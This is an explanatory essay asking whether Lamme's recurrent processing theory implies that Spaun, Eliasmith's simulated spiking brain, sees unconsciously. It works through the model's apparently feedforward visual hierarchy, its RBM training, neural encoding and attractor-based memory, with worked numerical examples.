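# Recurrent processing theory and the feedforward visual hierarchy of Spaun

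## Spaun, recurrent processing theory and the question between them

Spaun is a computer simulation of a brain, with about 2.5 million simulated nerve cells. It takes in images of digits through a single eye and answers by drawing with a single arm. Recurrent processing theory is the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's account of what makes seeing conscious. It holds that the later stages of the visual system have to send signals back to the earlier ones. Spaun's builders wanted to explain behaviour, not to test a theory of consciousness. But they modelled its visual system on the brain areas that Lamme's theory is about, and in their version signals appear to travel only from earlier stages to later ones. So one can ask what the theory implies about Spaun.

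### A simulated brain with one eye and one arm

Eliasmith and six colleagues at the University of Waterloo in Canada presented Spaun (Semantic Pointer Architecture Unified Network) in *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (2012). Other groups had already simulated far more neurons (a hundred billion, by one report), but none of those simulations produced a range of behaviour comparable to an animal's. Spaun is small but does a good deal. By Eliasmith's count in *Building a Behaving Brain*, an essay for general readers, it covers about twenty of the brain's roughly one thousand areas and has forty thousand times fewer neurons than a human being. A supercomputer needed about two and a half hours to simulate one second of its behaviour.

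The cells in Spaun are spiking neurons, which communicate by brief pulses, as most real neurons do. Spaun uses a simple variety called the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Input from other neurons raises or lowers its voltage, while some of the charge drains away. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a pulse, or spike, and starts again from rest. The spike then acts on the neurons further along through a simulated version of one of four chemical transmitters. Stewart, Choo and Eliasmith (2012), in *Spaun*, set details such as how long a neuron must rest between spikes to match measurements from the corresponding brain region.

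Spaun represents a digit as a vector, a list of numbers, carried by the joint firing pattern of a group of neurons rather than by any single neuron. Each neuron in the group fires most strongly for its own preferred vector. Eliasmith calls the compressed vectors that pass between the model's parts "semantic pointers". They are semantic because similar images yield similar vectors, and pointers because the model can recover details of the original image from them.

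Spaun's eye does not move, and the experimenter changes the picture in front of it. Each picture is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, shown for 150 milliseconds (ms) and followed by a 150 ms blank. The model also cannot shift its attention, so it cannot look again or choose what to look at. Eliasmith counts this among its limits, along with perception that hardly extends beyond the digits from 0 to 9.

The experimenter starts a task by showing Spaun the letter A and then a number from 0 to 7. Spaun's wiring stays the same between tasks, and several tasks use the same circuits. The results below come from Eliasmith's two accounts of the model, except for the copying result and the time per count, which come from Stewart and colleagues.

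| Code | Task | What Spaun has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Copy drawing | Draw a handwritten digit in the style of the original | Keeps loops and slants, though imperfectly |
| A1 | Image recognition | Draw the same digit in its own default hand | 94% correct on new digits; people manage about 98% |
| A2 | Reinforcement learning | Find the best of three options when rewards are uncertain | Changes its choices when the odds change |
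| A3 | Serial working memory | Repeat a list in order | Recalls the start and end of a list best, as people do |
| A4 | Counting | Add by counting on from a starting number | About 419 ms per count, inside the human range |
| A5 | Question answering | Name the digit at a position in a list, or the position of a digit | More errors near the middle of the list, a prediction for people |
| A6 | Rapid variable creation | Infer a rule from examples (0 0 7 4 gives 7 4) and apply it to a new case | The first neural architecture to solve the task |
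| A7 | Fluid reasoning | Complete a pattern such as 1 2 3; 5 6 7; 3 4 ? | 88% on an adjusted score; people average 89% |

In the memory task with the list 4, 3, 2, 6, the experimenter shows an A, a 3, an opening bracket, the four digits, a closing bracket and a question mark. At 300 ms per symbol, the question mark appears after 2.4 seconds. By then the visual system has compressed each digit in turn, another group of neurons has matched the result to a concept (FOUR, say), and working memory has added the concept and its position to a running trace of the list. The question mark causes the basal ganglia, a set of structures deep in the brain that in Spaun control the flow of information between areas, to switch the model from storing to recalling. Spaun then unpacks the list one item at a time and the arm draws each digit, starting more than a second after the image of the 4 has disappeared.

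The words "sees", "remembers" and "reports" describe functions here when applied to Spaun and the digits. An image drives the visual neurons, its effects persist, and they shape what the arm does. Whether any experience accompanies this is a separate question.

In *Spaun 2.0*, a 2018 thesis from the same group, Choo enlarged the model to about 6.6 million neurons and twelve tasks. "Spaun" without a number means the 2012 model.

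### The visual areas and the connections between them

In humans and other primates, signals from the eyes first reach the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) mainly at the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the head. The most important route for recognising objects runs from V1 through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex, or IT, on the underside of the brain. Neurons in V1 respond to simple features, such as an edge at a certain angle and position. Neurons in V2 and V4 respond to increasingly complex combinations and shapes, and some neurons in IT respond to whole categories, such as faces. The number of cells falls along this route, which Eliasmith interprets as compression of the image into a smaller description of its features. Spaun has a counterpart for each of the four areas.

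Connections between visual neurons run in three directions:

```
Feedforward    image → V1 → V2 → V4 → IT → memory and action
Lateral        V1 ↔ V1    V2 ↔ V2    V4 ↔ V4    IT ↔ IT
Feedback       V1 ← V2 ← V4 ← IT
```

Feedforward connections carry signals away from the eye. Lateral connections, which Lamme calls horizontal, join neurons within one area. Feedback connections lead from a later area to an earlier one. Processing is purely feedforward when signals only move from earlier stages to later ones. "Recurrence" means any loop through which activity influences itself. Lateral connections can form such a loop within an area, and feedback connections form one together with feedforward connections running the other way.

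A neuron in V1 illustrates the difference. It receives feedforward input from only a small patch of the scene. If a short slanted line falls in that patch, this input is enough for the neuron to signal the slant. Whether the line belongs to a square or to the background depends on other lines well outside the patch, yet V1 neurons respond differently in the two cases. *Feedforward, horizontal, and feedback processing in the visual cortex* (Lamme, Supèr and Spekreijse, 1998) attributes context effects like this one to lateral interactions within areas and to feedback from higher areas.

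According to Lamme (2006), in *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness*, each level of the visual cortex takes only about 10 ms, so information about a new image spreads through the whole brain within 100 to 150 ms. Lamme calls this first wave of signals the feedforward sweep. It lasts about as long as Spaun is shown each image.

Vision scientists still disagree about what feedback is for. Thirteen researchers from both sides set out the debate in *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* (Peters, DiCarlo and colleagues, 2024). On one view, recognition largely consists of filtering the image in stages until only the useful information is left. On the other, the brain has a model of how scenes produce images, and higher areas send predictions down to be compared with input from the eyes. The group suspect that the primate brain does some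 of each. The two views are hard to tell apart using clear, high-contrast images, because under either view feedback should make little difference to recognizing them quickly. Spaun's digits are mostly images of this kind, so its high score on them is not evidence that a brain could do without feedback.

### Two senses of "conscious"

Ned Block's *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995) distinguishes two of the several senses of the word "conscious". Phenomenal consciousness is having an experience, so that there is something it is like for the person having it. Access consciousness is the availability of information for thinking and acting on. For example, someone deep in conversation might realise at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering in the street for some time. On Block's reading, this person was hearing the drill all along and so was phenomenally conscious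 of it, but became access conscious of it only at noon, when they could use the information, for instance by getting up to shut the window.

Access consciousness is easier to define than phenomenal consciousness. For Block, a state is access conscious if its content is ready for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. He gives speech the least weight because he wants to allow that chimpanzees could be access conscious. Spaun's inability to talk would therefore not rule it out, though how much rational control a system with eight tasks has is debatable. Block offers no non-circular definition of phenomenal consciousness, only synonyms and examples, such as what it is like to see, to hear or to be in pain.

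Not everybody accepts this description of the drill. One could reply that before noon there was no experience of the noise, only auditory processing that could become conscious once attention turned to it. Much of the dispute over Lamme's theory is the same disagreement about vision.

### What the theory might imply for Spaun

Lamme and Pieter Roelfsema distinguished the feedforward sweep from recurrent processing in *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing* (2000), and Lamme later based a theory of consciousness on the distinction. *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025) presents it as one of five rival theories, each argued by its own defenders. According to recurrent processing theory, the feedforward sweep is unconscious however far into the brain it travels. Phenomenal consciousness arises when visual areas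 start to exchange signals, and this local recurrence may be enough by itself. If the exchange spreads to the frontal cortex, access follows, and the person can attend to, remember and report what they see.

Lamme (2020), in *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing*, argues that recognition is not yet conscious seeing. A cell in IT can signal that a face is present, but this is far from consciously seeing the face. When Spaun is shown a handwritten 4, the image passes through its counterparts of V1, V2, V4 and IT. Spaun stores the digit in memory and later draws it with its arm. If signals in those visual areas travel in only one direction, does recurrent processing theory imply that Spaun sees the digit unconsciously, even though it remembers and reports it correctly?

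Spaun's correct answers do not settle this. Lamme argues that researchers should stop treating behaviour as the gold standard for consciousness and give evidence about the brain equal weight. Lamme usually applies this argument to people and monkeys who may have experienced something that they fail to report. Spaun would be the opposite case, because it would report something without experiencing it. Block imagines a human version based on blindsight, a condition in which some patients with damage to V1 insist that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess correctly what is there when pressed. Block's hypothetical "superblindsighter" knows without being pressed that there is an X on the blind side, but has no visual experience of it. Block does not know of a real case and claims only that the idea makes sense.

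The question is only what recurrent processing theory implies about Spaun, so one can pursue it without believing the theory. Many researchers do not believe it. According to global neuronal workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and according to higher-order theories, a perceptual state is conscious only if a further state represents or monitors it. Supporters of these theories would want to inspect different parts of Spaun. The debate that Mudrik and colleagues record turned up more controversy than agreement, even on what consciousness is.

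The question does not presuppose that Spaun is a candidate for experience, since one can check whether a model meets a condition without supposing that whatever meets it feels something. Still, Lamme's theory does not exclude a simulation from the start. The summary table in Mudrik and colleagues lists the theory as functionalist, meaning that what counts is the job a process does and not the material that does it. On this account, recurrent signals are how most brains happen to do that job. That leaves some room for argument over whether a missing connection matters in itself or only because some function is lost with it.

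Either way, one has to start from the wiring, which is easier to inspect in Spaun than in any animal because Eliasmith's group put the model and its scripts online. Stewart and colleagues explain that a group of neurons connected back to itself can act as a memory, since its activity continues after the input stops. Spaun relies on these loops for memory, but they seem to lie outside its visual areas.

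## How Spaun's visual pathway compresses an image

A handwritten 2 enters Spaun as 784 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in a 28-by-28 image. Spaun's visual pathway compresses these to 50 numbers by the time the signal reaches its counterpart of IT. These 50 numbers are the semantic pointer for this particular 2, and they are the only information about the image that Spaun uses when it later names or copies the digit.

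### From 784 numbers to 50

The widths of the layers come second-hand, from *Eliasmith 2012 supplemental I* (2012), a blogger's reading notes on the technical supplement to Eliasmith's paper. The blogger ties the first layer to V1 and the last to IT. Assigning the two middle layers to V2 and V4 is an inference from their order. (The blogger also writes 728 for the size of the image, evidently a slip for 784.)

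| Stage | Width | Weights on the connections from the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 784 | none |
| V1 | 1,000 | 784,000 |
| V2 | 500 | 500,000 |
| V4 | 300 | 150,000 |
| IT | 50 | 15,000 |

Each number in the last column is the product of the sizes of two adjacent layers, because in this kind of network every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. There are about 1.4 million weights, which are numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another.

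The first step, from the image to V1, lengthens the description from 784 numbers to 1,000 and changes what the numbers represent. Each pixel value gives the brightness of one spot, while many of the V1 units, like neurons in a real V1, respond to an edge at a particular place and angle. Engineers call such a detector a Gabor filter. The compression starts at V2, and by IT the description is about sixteen times shorter than the image.

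Spaun only has to tell apart pictures made of a few pen strokes. Fifty numbers are enough to do that fairly well because the network learns the regularities of strokes during training. That much compression would not work for arbitrary 784-pixel images, nearly all of which look like static.

### Training runs the network in both directions

Stewart and colleagues built the visual hierarchy by adapting a deep belief network, a design they took from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Eric Hunsberger, from the same laboratory, explained the method in tutorial slides, *How to Train Spaun's Visual System* (Hunsberger, 2015). The slides date from three years after the 2012 model, so they are a better guide to the general method than to the model's exact settings.

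A deep belief network is a stack of simpler networks called restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs). An RBM has a visible layer, which holds the data, and a hidden layer, which comes to represent features of the data. "Restricted" means that units connect only to units in the other layer, so there are no lateral connections within a layer.

It can run upward, from an image to its features, or downward, from features to an image:

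```
upward      h_j = σ( Σ_i w_ij v_i + c_j )
downward    v_i = σ( Σ_j w_ij h_j + b_i )

            σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))
```

Here v_i is the value of visible unit i, h_j is the value of hidden unit j, and b_i and c_j are biases, which make a unit more or less likely to turn on regardless of its input. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, so one can read its output as the probability that the unit is on. Both lines use the same weight w_ij, so a hidden unit that responds to a pixel on the way up also makes that pixel more likely to be on on the way down.

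Training adjusts the weights and biases until the images in the training set become probable according to the network. To make "probable" exact, one gives every combination of visible and hidden values an energy:

```
E(v,h) = − vᵀWh − bᵀv − cᵀh

p(v,h) = e^(−E(v,h)) / Z
```

W is the table of weights, and Z is the sum of e^(−E) over all combinations, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Low energy means high probability. A positive weight between a pixel and a hidden unit lowers the energy when both are on, which makes that pairing more likely.

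An RBM with two pixels and one hidden unit is small enough to work by hand. Let both weights be 2, both pixel biases −1 and the hidden bias −2. The energy is then −2v₁h − 2v₂h + v₁ + v₂ + 2h, and there are eight combinations:

| Pixels | Energy, hidden unit off | Energy, hidden unit on | Probability of these pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 0 | 2 | 30% |
| Only the first on | 1 | 1 | 20% |
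| Only the second on | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| Both on | 2 | 0 | 30% |

The eight values of e^(−E) add up to Z = 3.74. For the top row, e⁰ + e⁻² is 1.135, and dividing by 3.74 gives 30%. Using unrounded values, the network assigns a probability of 61% to matching pixels and 39% to mismatched ones. If the two pixels always match in the training images, 61% is too low, and training should raise it.

One training step goes like this:

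1. Show the network an image with both pixels on. The hidden unit receives 2 + 2 − 2 = 2, and σ(2) is 0.88, so it will probably come on. Say that it does.
2. Run the network downward. Each pixel receives 2 − 1 = 1, and σ(1) is 0.73. Say that chance turns the first pixel on and leaves the second off.
3. Run it upward again from this faulty reconstruction. The hidden unit receives 2 − 2 = 0, which gives it an even chance. Say that it comes on.
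4. Compare the two upward passes. The first pixel and the hidden unit were on together both times, so their weight stays at 2. The second pixel and the hidden unit were on together for the real image but not for the reconstruction, so their weight goes up. With a learning rate of 0.1, it becomes 2.1.

The next time the hidden unit turns on, the second pixel will turn on with probability 0.75 instead of 0.73. A full step would also adjust the biases. After many such steps on many images, the network reconstructs matching pixels much more reliably.

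This procedure is called contrastive divergence, and Hunsberger derives its rule from the energy function. To make the data more probable, each weight should change in proportion to the difference between two averages:

```
Δw_ij = ε ( ⟨v_i h_j⟩_data − ⟨v_i h_j⟩_model )
```

The first average is how often pixel i and hidden unit j are on together when the network's input is real images. The second is how often they would be on together if the network generated images on its own. The learning rate is ε. The second average can be computed from the table for the toy network, but with 784 pixels and 1,000 hidden units it would require summing over 2 to the power of 1,784 combinations, a number with more than 500 digits. Contrastive divergence replaces this sum with a few passes from the hidden units down to the pixels and back up, starting from a real image.

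After the first RBM is trained on the images, its hidden values become the training data for a second RBM, and so on for a third and a fourth. Each learns "features on features", as Hunsberger puts it. The slides use MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, while the blogger's notes on the supplement mention natural images.

Layers trained one at a time may not work well together, so a last stage called fine-tuning adjusts the whole stack at once. Hunsberger describes training the stack either as a classifier, which has to output the right category, or as an autoencoder, which has to reproduce its own input. An autoencoder needs a second half that expands the 50 numbers back into 784 so that its output can be compared with the original picture. Both approaches use backpropagation, which computes the output, measures the error, and works backward through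 the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error.

### Only the upward weights seem to be in use

So signals travel from IT to V1 while the builders are training the network. For recurrent processing theory, it matters only whether they still do so when the finished model processes an image of a 2.

The published descriptions suggest that the downward passes of contrastive divergence and the backward passes of fine-tuning do not run while Spaun performs its tasks. Eliasmith describes a visual hierarchy that compresses its input and a motor hierarchy that decompresses its own. He also notes that connection weights change in only one of the eight tasks, which involves learning from rewards, so the visual weights stay fixed in the other seven. Both kinds of pass exist to change weights, so they would serve no purpose in those tasks. The laboratory's walk-through of a task, on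 the University of Waterloo's *Semantic Pointer Architecture* page, traces the image from V1 through V2 and V4 to IT and then to memory, and describes no return path.

This is strong evidence but not quite proof, because Stewart and colleagues do not say whether the finished network keeps its downward weights, and a short description can omit a connection that exists in the code. The natural reading is that Spaun's visual hierarchy is purely feedforward when it runs, with no lateral connections, since RBMs have none.

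The downward passes during training determined the upward weights. In the toy network, for example, a weight is 2.1 because a reconstruction went wrong. But when a trained RBM runs upward only, it computes only the first of the two formulas above. If its weights were copied into a network that had never run downward, that network would produce the same outputs.

### Turning units into spiking neurons

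The units of an RBM hold numbers, but Spaun's neurons fire spikes. To convert between the two, Stewart and colleagues use the Neural Engineering Framework, a general method for making groups of spiking neurons carry out a calculation. Its encoding step turns numbers into spikes, and its decoding step estimates the numbers from the spikes.

Take a group of neurons that has to represent a vector x. Each neuron has a preferred vector e, and the current J that flows into it depends on how well x matches e:

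```
J = α (e · x) + J_bias
```

The gain α sets how sensitive the neuron is, and J_bias is a constant background current. The total current J drives the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. On a poster about Spaun, Bekolay, Stewart and colleagues give the equation for the neuron's voltage V as dV/dt = −(V − JR)/RC, where R and C are the resistance and capacitance of the cell membrane. The voltage drifts toward JR. The neuron stays silent if JR is below the firing threshold, and fires more often the further JR is above it.

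Decoding converts spikes back into numbers. For example, two neurons could represent a number x between −1 and 1. One fires faster as x increases, at 50 + 50x spikes per second, and the other fires slower, at 50 − 50x. If x is 0.4, they fire at 70 and 30. Multiplying the first rate by 0.01 and the second by −0.01, then adding the results, gives 0.4 again. These multipliers are the decoding weights.

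Real firing rates do not follow straight lines like these, so two neurons would give a poor estimate. The framework uses many neurons with different gains and preferred vectors, and finds the decoding weights d that make the squared error over all values of x as small as possible:

```
d = Γ⁻¹ Υ      Γ_ij = ∫ a_i a_j dx      Υ_j = ∫ a_j x dx
```

Here a_i is the firing rate of neuron i. The matrix Γ records how much the neurons' responses overlap, and Υ records how each response correlates with the value to be recovered. Replacing x with f(x) in the last integral recovers the function f(x) instead of x.

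Spaun contains no separate decoder sitting between two groups of neurons. The method folds everything into the strength of the connection from neuron i in one group to neuron j in the next:

```
ω_ij = α_j e_j · M d_i
```

Reading from the right, d_i recovers the first group's vector, M is the calculation to perform on it, and e_j and α_j encode the result for the second group. For a visual layer, the trained weights can serve as M and the squeezing function σ as f. This decoding happens in the forward connections, each time one group passes its result to the next, and does not involve feedback.

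Hunsberger's slides describe a more direct method, in which the network is trained with the response curve of a leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron in place of σ. Backpropagation uses the slope of each unit's response curve, and for these neurons the slope is infinite at the threshold. Hunsberger therefore smooths the curve slightly at that point and calls the result a soft LIF neuron. He also adds random noise during training to imitate the irregularity of spikes, so that the network loses less accuracy when spikes replace smooth firing rates.

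It is unclear how much of the original Spaun's visual hierarchy spikes, because the sources conflict. According to the blogger's notes on the supplement, no layer below IT does. Stewart and colleagues write that all components consist of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. In a 2023 talk, *How to build a brain*, Eliasmith said that only a small piece of the motor system was not spiking. The published plots of Spaun's activity go straight from the stimulus to IT, which fits the blogger's version, but the group may also have chosen to leave out V1, V2 and V4. Signals travel in the same direction in every version, but their timing differs.

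### How soon IT responds

When a spike arrives at a synapse, it causes a current in the receiving neuron that dies away gradually. The time constant τ is the time the current takes to fall to about 37% of its starting value. Eliasmith explains that four such constants, one for each transmitter, govern the dynamics of Spaun's behaviour, and that the group took them from experiments instead of fitting them to the model's results. Most connections in the cortex use AMPA receptors, which have time constants of a few milliseconds, and NMDA receptors, whose time constants are often around 100 ms.

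That is enough for a rough estimate. Suppose the 2 appears suddenly and stays on. Each synapse smooths the signal, and after n of them in a row the response has reached this fraction of its final level:

```
1 − e^(−t/τ) × [ 1 + t/τ + (t/τ)²/2! + ... + (t/τ)^(n−1)/(n−1)! ]
```

The time constants in the table are typical round values, not Spaun's settings, and the sum excludes the few milliseconds a neuron may need to reach its threshold.

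| Assumption | IT reaches half its final response | IT reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Four fast synapses, 5 ms each (all layers spike) | 18 ms | 33 ms |
| One fast synapse, 5 ms (only IT spikes) | 3 ms | 12 ms |
| Four slow synapses, 100 ms each | 367 ms | 668 ms |

The last row cannot describe Spaun, because the image is on for only 150 ms. By then IT would have reached about 7% of its final response, which would make 94% accuracy hard to explain. So the forward route must rely mainly on fast synapses or have few synapses, and IT probably settles within a few tens of milliseconds. That is in the same range as the 10 ms per level that Lamme gives for the feedforward sweep in a real brain.

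If the pathway is feedforward, V1's activity after that does not depend on IT. V1 settles before IT does, and its activity then stays the same until the picture changes, apart from any irregularity in its spikes. A V1 unit that responds to part of the curve of the 2 gives the same response at 40 ms as at 140 ms, although by 40 ms IT already has a pointer that the rest of the model can use to identify the digit as a 2. This pointer is available in IT for well over 100 ms while the picture is still visible, but it has no effect on V1. When the blank follows, activity in all four areas fades about as quickly as it built up. Anything Spaun retains of the 2 after that is held in working memory.

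### Recognising the 2 and copying it

The group tested Spaun's digit recognition on MNIST images that they had not used for training. Guessing would give 10% accuracy. Spaun classified 94% correctly, compared with about 98% for people, so it made roughly three times as many mistakes as they do.

The human and Spaun figures are only loosely comparable. The human figure comes from a study by Chaaban and Scheessele, listed in Eliasmith's references as *Human performance on the USPS database*, and USPS is a different collection of digits from the one used to test Spaun. The gap of four percentage points is therefore weak evidence of a difference between people and the model. The 94% also doesn't measure the visual hierarchy alone, because Spaun has to match the pointer to a concept before it can answer, and an error could arise in that step too.

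The copying task, in which Spaun has to keep the style of the original, shows more about what the 50 numbers contain. Some people write a 2 with a loop at the bottom and some without, and Spaun's copies usually keep this difference. Its copies of a 6 also keep where the loop joins.

In the task Stewart and colleagues call "tracing from memory", Spaun converts a digit's semantic pointer into arm movements rather than calling up the picture and following its outline. For each digit, the group took five visibly different examples and defined a sequence of arm movements to draw each one. They then used the framework described above to solve for connection weights that turn each example's semantic pointer into the matching movements. When Spaun sees a new 2, the basal ganglia send the digit's pointer from working memory through these connections to the motor system.

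The mapping is linear, so it blends and extrapolates. If the pointer for a new 2 lies halfway between those for an upright 2 and a slanted 2, the movements will also be halfway between, and the arm will draw a 2 with about half the slant. This explains why the copies resemble the originals but are imperfect. A quirk that none of the five examples shares has no matching movement, even if the pointer preserves it.

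So the 50 numbers hold more than the category. Pointers for different 2s are similar enough for Spaun to recognise them all as 2s, but different enough to guide the arm. But Spaun never needs to produce an image during the task. Visual detail only moves forward, from the eye to the pointer and then to the arm.

### Turning a pointer back into an image

In computing, a pointer is a short address where a program can find a larger piece of data, and dereferencing the pointer means fetching that data. Eliasmith's group borrowed both terms, but unlike an ordinary pointer, a semantic pointer carries part of the content it points to. In the teaching slides from the Centre for Theoretical Neuroscience's *Cognitive Modelling*, the pointer defines a "surface" level of meaning and gives access to a "deep" one.

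For an image, dereferencing would mean running the visual hierarchy backward. Applying the downward formula to the 50 numbers for the 2 would give 300 values, and applying it repeatedly would give 500, then 1,000, and finally 784 pixels. The result would be a reconstruction, based only on what the pointer preserved and what the weights encode about digits in general. It would probably omit a stray speck of ink next to the 2.

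Spaun does dereference pointers in its motor system. When it draws, a compressed command passes down the motor hierarchy and expands into detailed control signals for the arm. This is feedforward by the definition used for the visual areas, because the signals move from earlier stages of processing to later ones, toward the output. The word "down" can make it sound like feedback, but it refers only to the direction in the hierarchy.

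No published task description includes a step in which Spaun also dereferences the visual pointer while looking at the 2, and none of the eight tasks seems to require one. Recognition needs only the match between pointer and concept, and copying uses the direct mapping to the arm.

The demonstration videos include pictures decoded for the audience, which can give the opposite impression. In the 2023 talk, Eliasmith showed the spikes in part of the visual cortex, overlaid with a picture of the digit that he had decoded from the spikes alone. An experimenter can decode a picture from a monkey's neurons too, without adding a connection to the monkey's brain. The 2012 paper includes similar plots, which translate the activity of other areas into concepts, and Eliasmith points out there that the model does not use this decoding.

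A visual pointer in Spaun therefore allows a reconstruction, in the sense that the pointer contains the information and training produces weights that could extract it. To make the reconstruction part of seeing, someone would have to add the connections and let the result affect V1 while the image is still being processed.

### The vision of Spaun 2.0

According to Choo, the newer model's extended visual system takes full-colour images of 256 by 256 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each image contains 196,608 numbers, about 250 times as many as a picture of a digit. Eliasmith said in the 2023 talk that the model sorts images into a thousand categories. In one task, it compares two photographs and writes a 1 if they show the same kind of thing, such as two monkeys, and a 0 if they do not. It now reads characters as accurately as people do. On photographs it does somewhat worse than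 the laboratory's best non-spiking network, though Eliasmith calls it competitive.

In the talk, Eliasmith said Spaun 2.0 has 6.3 million neurons and about 20 billion connections, up from 7.5 billion connections in the original Spaun. Choo put the neuron count at 6.6 million. Eliasmith did not explain the difference, which does not affect the visual wiring.

A stack of fully connected RBMs would be poorly suited to images of this size. With nearly 200,000 inputs, even a first layer of 1,000 units would need almost 200 million weights. The usual solution is a convolutional network, which needs far fewer weights because it applies the same small set of filters at every position in the image. In the same laboratory, Hunsberger developed spiking versions of such networks, including a modified form of AlexNet, a well-known photograph classifier, and described them in *Spiking Deep Neural Networks*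 (Hunsberger, 2017). The group's simulation software, Nengo, includes a public example of a similar network, *ImageNet ILSVRC-2012 classifier with a spiking CNN*, which shows each photograph for 100 ms. ImageNet's 2012 challenge had a thousand categories, the same number as Spaun 2.0.

This may be the network inside Spaun 2.0, but the evidence is circumstantial. The laboratory, the type of neuron and the number of categories all match. If Spaun 2.0 does use this network, its new visual system is probably feedforward as well, because a standard convolutional network passes signals in only one direction.

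Choo's and Eliasmith's descriptions of the changes also suggest that the visual areas gained no feedback or lateral connections. Choo's summary lists a larger visual system, a motor system that adapts to unfamiliar forces on the arm, and the ability to follow instructions. Eliasmith told his audience that the overall architecture had not changed much, and that the group had mostly made some parts bigger and others more sophisticated. Neither mentions such connections, which would have been a notable addition to a model that aims to resemble the brain, but neither rules them out. The code is online as xchoo's *Spaun2.0*, so anyone who wants a definite answer can look for a connection from a later visual layer to an earlier one. In March 2023 Eliasmith was still presenting version 2.0 as the group's current model.

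## Where Spaun's loops are and what they carry

Spaun needs loops for most of its tasks. Its working memory consists of neurons that keep one another active, and it chooses what to do next through a loop that runs from the cortex through the basal ganglia and back. But the published descriptions include no loop in the connections among V1, V2, V4 and IT. Whether loops elsewhere could satisfy recurrent processing theory is a separate question.

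### How a group of neurons holds a number

Slow synapses alone cannot hold a signal for the second or more between when a picture disappears and when Spaun draws it. With a time constant of 100 ms, less than 1/20,000 of the signal remains after one second.

A group of neurons can hold a value for longer if it connects back to itself and so supplies its own input. Such a group is an attractor network, meaning that its activity settles into a stable pattern and stays there. Eliasmith (2005), in *A Unified Approach to Building and Controlling Spiking Attractor Networks*, gives a general rule for building one. The modeller first writes down how the stored value x should behave:

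```
dx/dt = A x + B u
```

Here u is the external input, B sets how strongly u affects x, and A sets how x changes by itself. A memory should add its input to what it already holds and otherwise stay the same, so A is 0 and B is 1.

Neurons do not follow this equation automatically, because the current at a synapse leaks away. With a time constant τ, the value follows this equation instead:

```
τ dx/dt = −x + A′x + B′u
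```

The term −x is the leak, A′x is the signal that the group sends back to itself, and B′u is the signal from outside. For the two equations to agree, the connections need these values:

```
A′ = τA + 1
B′ = τB
```

When x is a vector, A and B are matrices, and the 1 becomes the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The connection weights come from the earlier formula, ω_ij = α_j e_j · M d_i, with A′ in place of M and neurons i and j now in the same group.

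For a memory, A′ is 1 and B′ is τ. The group feeds its full value back to itself, which exactly cancels the leak.

Suppose τ is 100 ms and the neurons can represent numbers between −1 and 1. An input of 4 arrives for 150 ms, the time Spaun sees each picture. The value the neurons represent rises from 0 at 4 per second, reaches 0.6, and stays there when the input stops. Engineers call this network an integrator because it adds up its input over time. If the input stayed on, the value would reach the limit of 1 after 250 ms and rise no further. Nengo's *Integrator* demonstration saturates in the same way when the user leaves the input on.

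The connections have to be very accurate. If the group sends back only 99% of its value, the leak exceeds the feedback by 1% of x, and x shrinks with a time constant of 0.1/0.01, or 10 seconds. If it sends back 101%, x grows at the same rate.

| Share of the value sent back | Value at the start | After 1 second | After 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no loop) | 0.6 | 0.00003 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
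| 100% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 101% | 0.6 | 0.66 | At the upper limit |

Critics of this theory of memory doubt that a living brain could tune its connections so finely. MacNeil and Eliasmith (2011), in *Fine-Tuning and the Stability of Recurrent Neural Networks*, replied with a simulation of the 40 or so neurons that hold a goldfish's eyes in position. Its synapses had a time constant of 100 ms. With weights calculated by the framework's usual method, the stored eye position drifted with an average time constant of 41 seconds, compared with 29 to 95 seconds in real goldfish. This corresponds to the network sending back about 99.8% of the value. Random changes of about 30% to the weights cut the network's time constant to 11 seconds. The network recovered when the simulation adjusted the weights using the small corrective movements that eyes make anyway.

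Even well-chosen weights allow some drift, because the decoded value is never quite exact, spikes deliver an uneven current, and neurons are noisy. The goldfish figures suggest that loops of this kind can easily hold a value for the few seconds that Spaun's tasks require, but the figures do not measure Spaun's own memory, which holds long vectors instead of a single eye position.

The rule can also clear a memory. If A is −5, then A′ is 0.5 and the value loses nearly two-thirds of its size every 0.2 seconds. Eliasmith's 2005 paper adds control signals to attractor networks, so another part of a model can change how long the network holds a value.

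### How a list fits into one vector

Spaun has eight separate memory systems, according to Stewart and colleagues. They store the current task, intermediate results and the digits it has seen. Adding the vectors for the digits in a list would lose their order, because TWO + SIX is the same as SIX + TWO.

Spaun therefore combines each digit with a vector for its position before adding it to the list. It stores a 2 followed by a 6 as

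```
TWO ⊗ P1 + SIX ⊗ P2
```

The symbol ⊗ stands for circular convolution, an operation that turns two vectors into a third of the same length:

```
(a ⊗ b)_k = Σ_j a_j b_(k−j)
```

The entries are numbered from 0, and an index that goes past either end wraps around to the other. For example, if P1 is (0, 1, 0, 0) and P2 is (0, 0, 1, 0), convolving a vector with P1 moves its entries one place to the right, with the last entry moving to the front, and convolving it with P2 moves them two places.

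```
TWO                 ( 1,  1, −1, −1)
SIX                 ( 1, −1,  1, −1)

TWO ⊗ P1            (−1,  1,  1, −1)
SIX ⊗ P2            ( 1, −1,  1, −1)
Stored list         ( 0,  0,  2, −2)
```

Moving the stored list back one place to find the digit in position 1 gives (0, 2, −2, 0). This is neither TWO nor SIX, but multiplying matching entries and adding the results measures its similarity to each. The score is 4 for TWO and −4 for SIX, so the answer is TWO. For position 2, moving the list back two places gives (2, −2, 0, 0), which scores 0 for TWO and 4 for SIX, so the answer is SIX.

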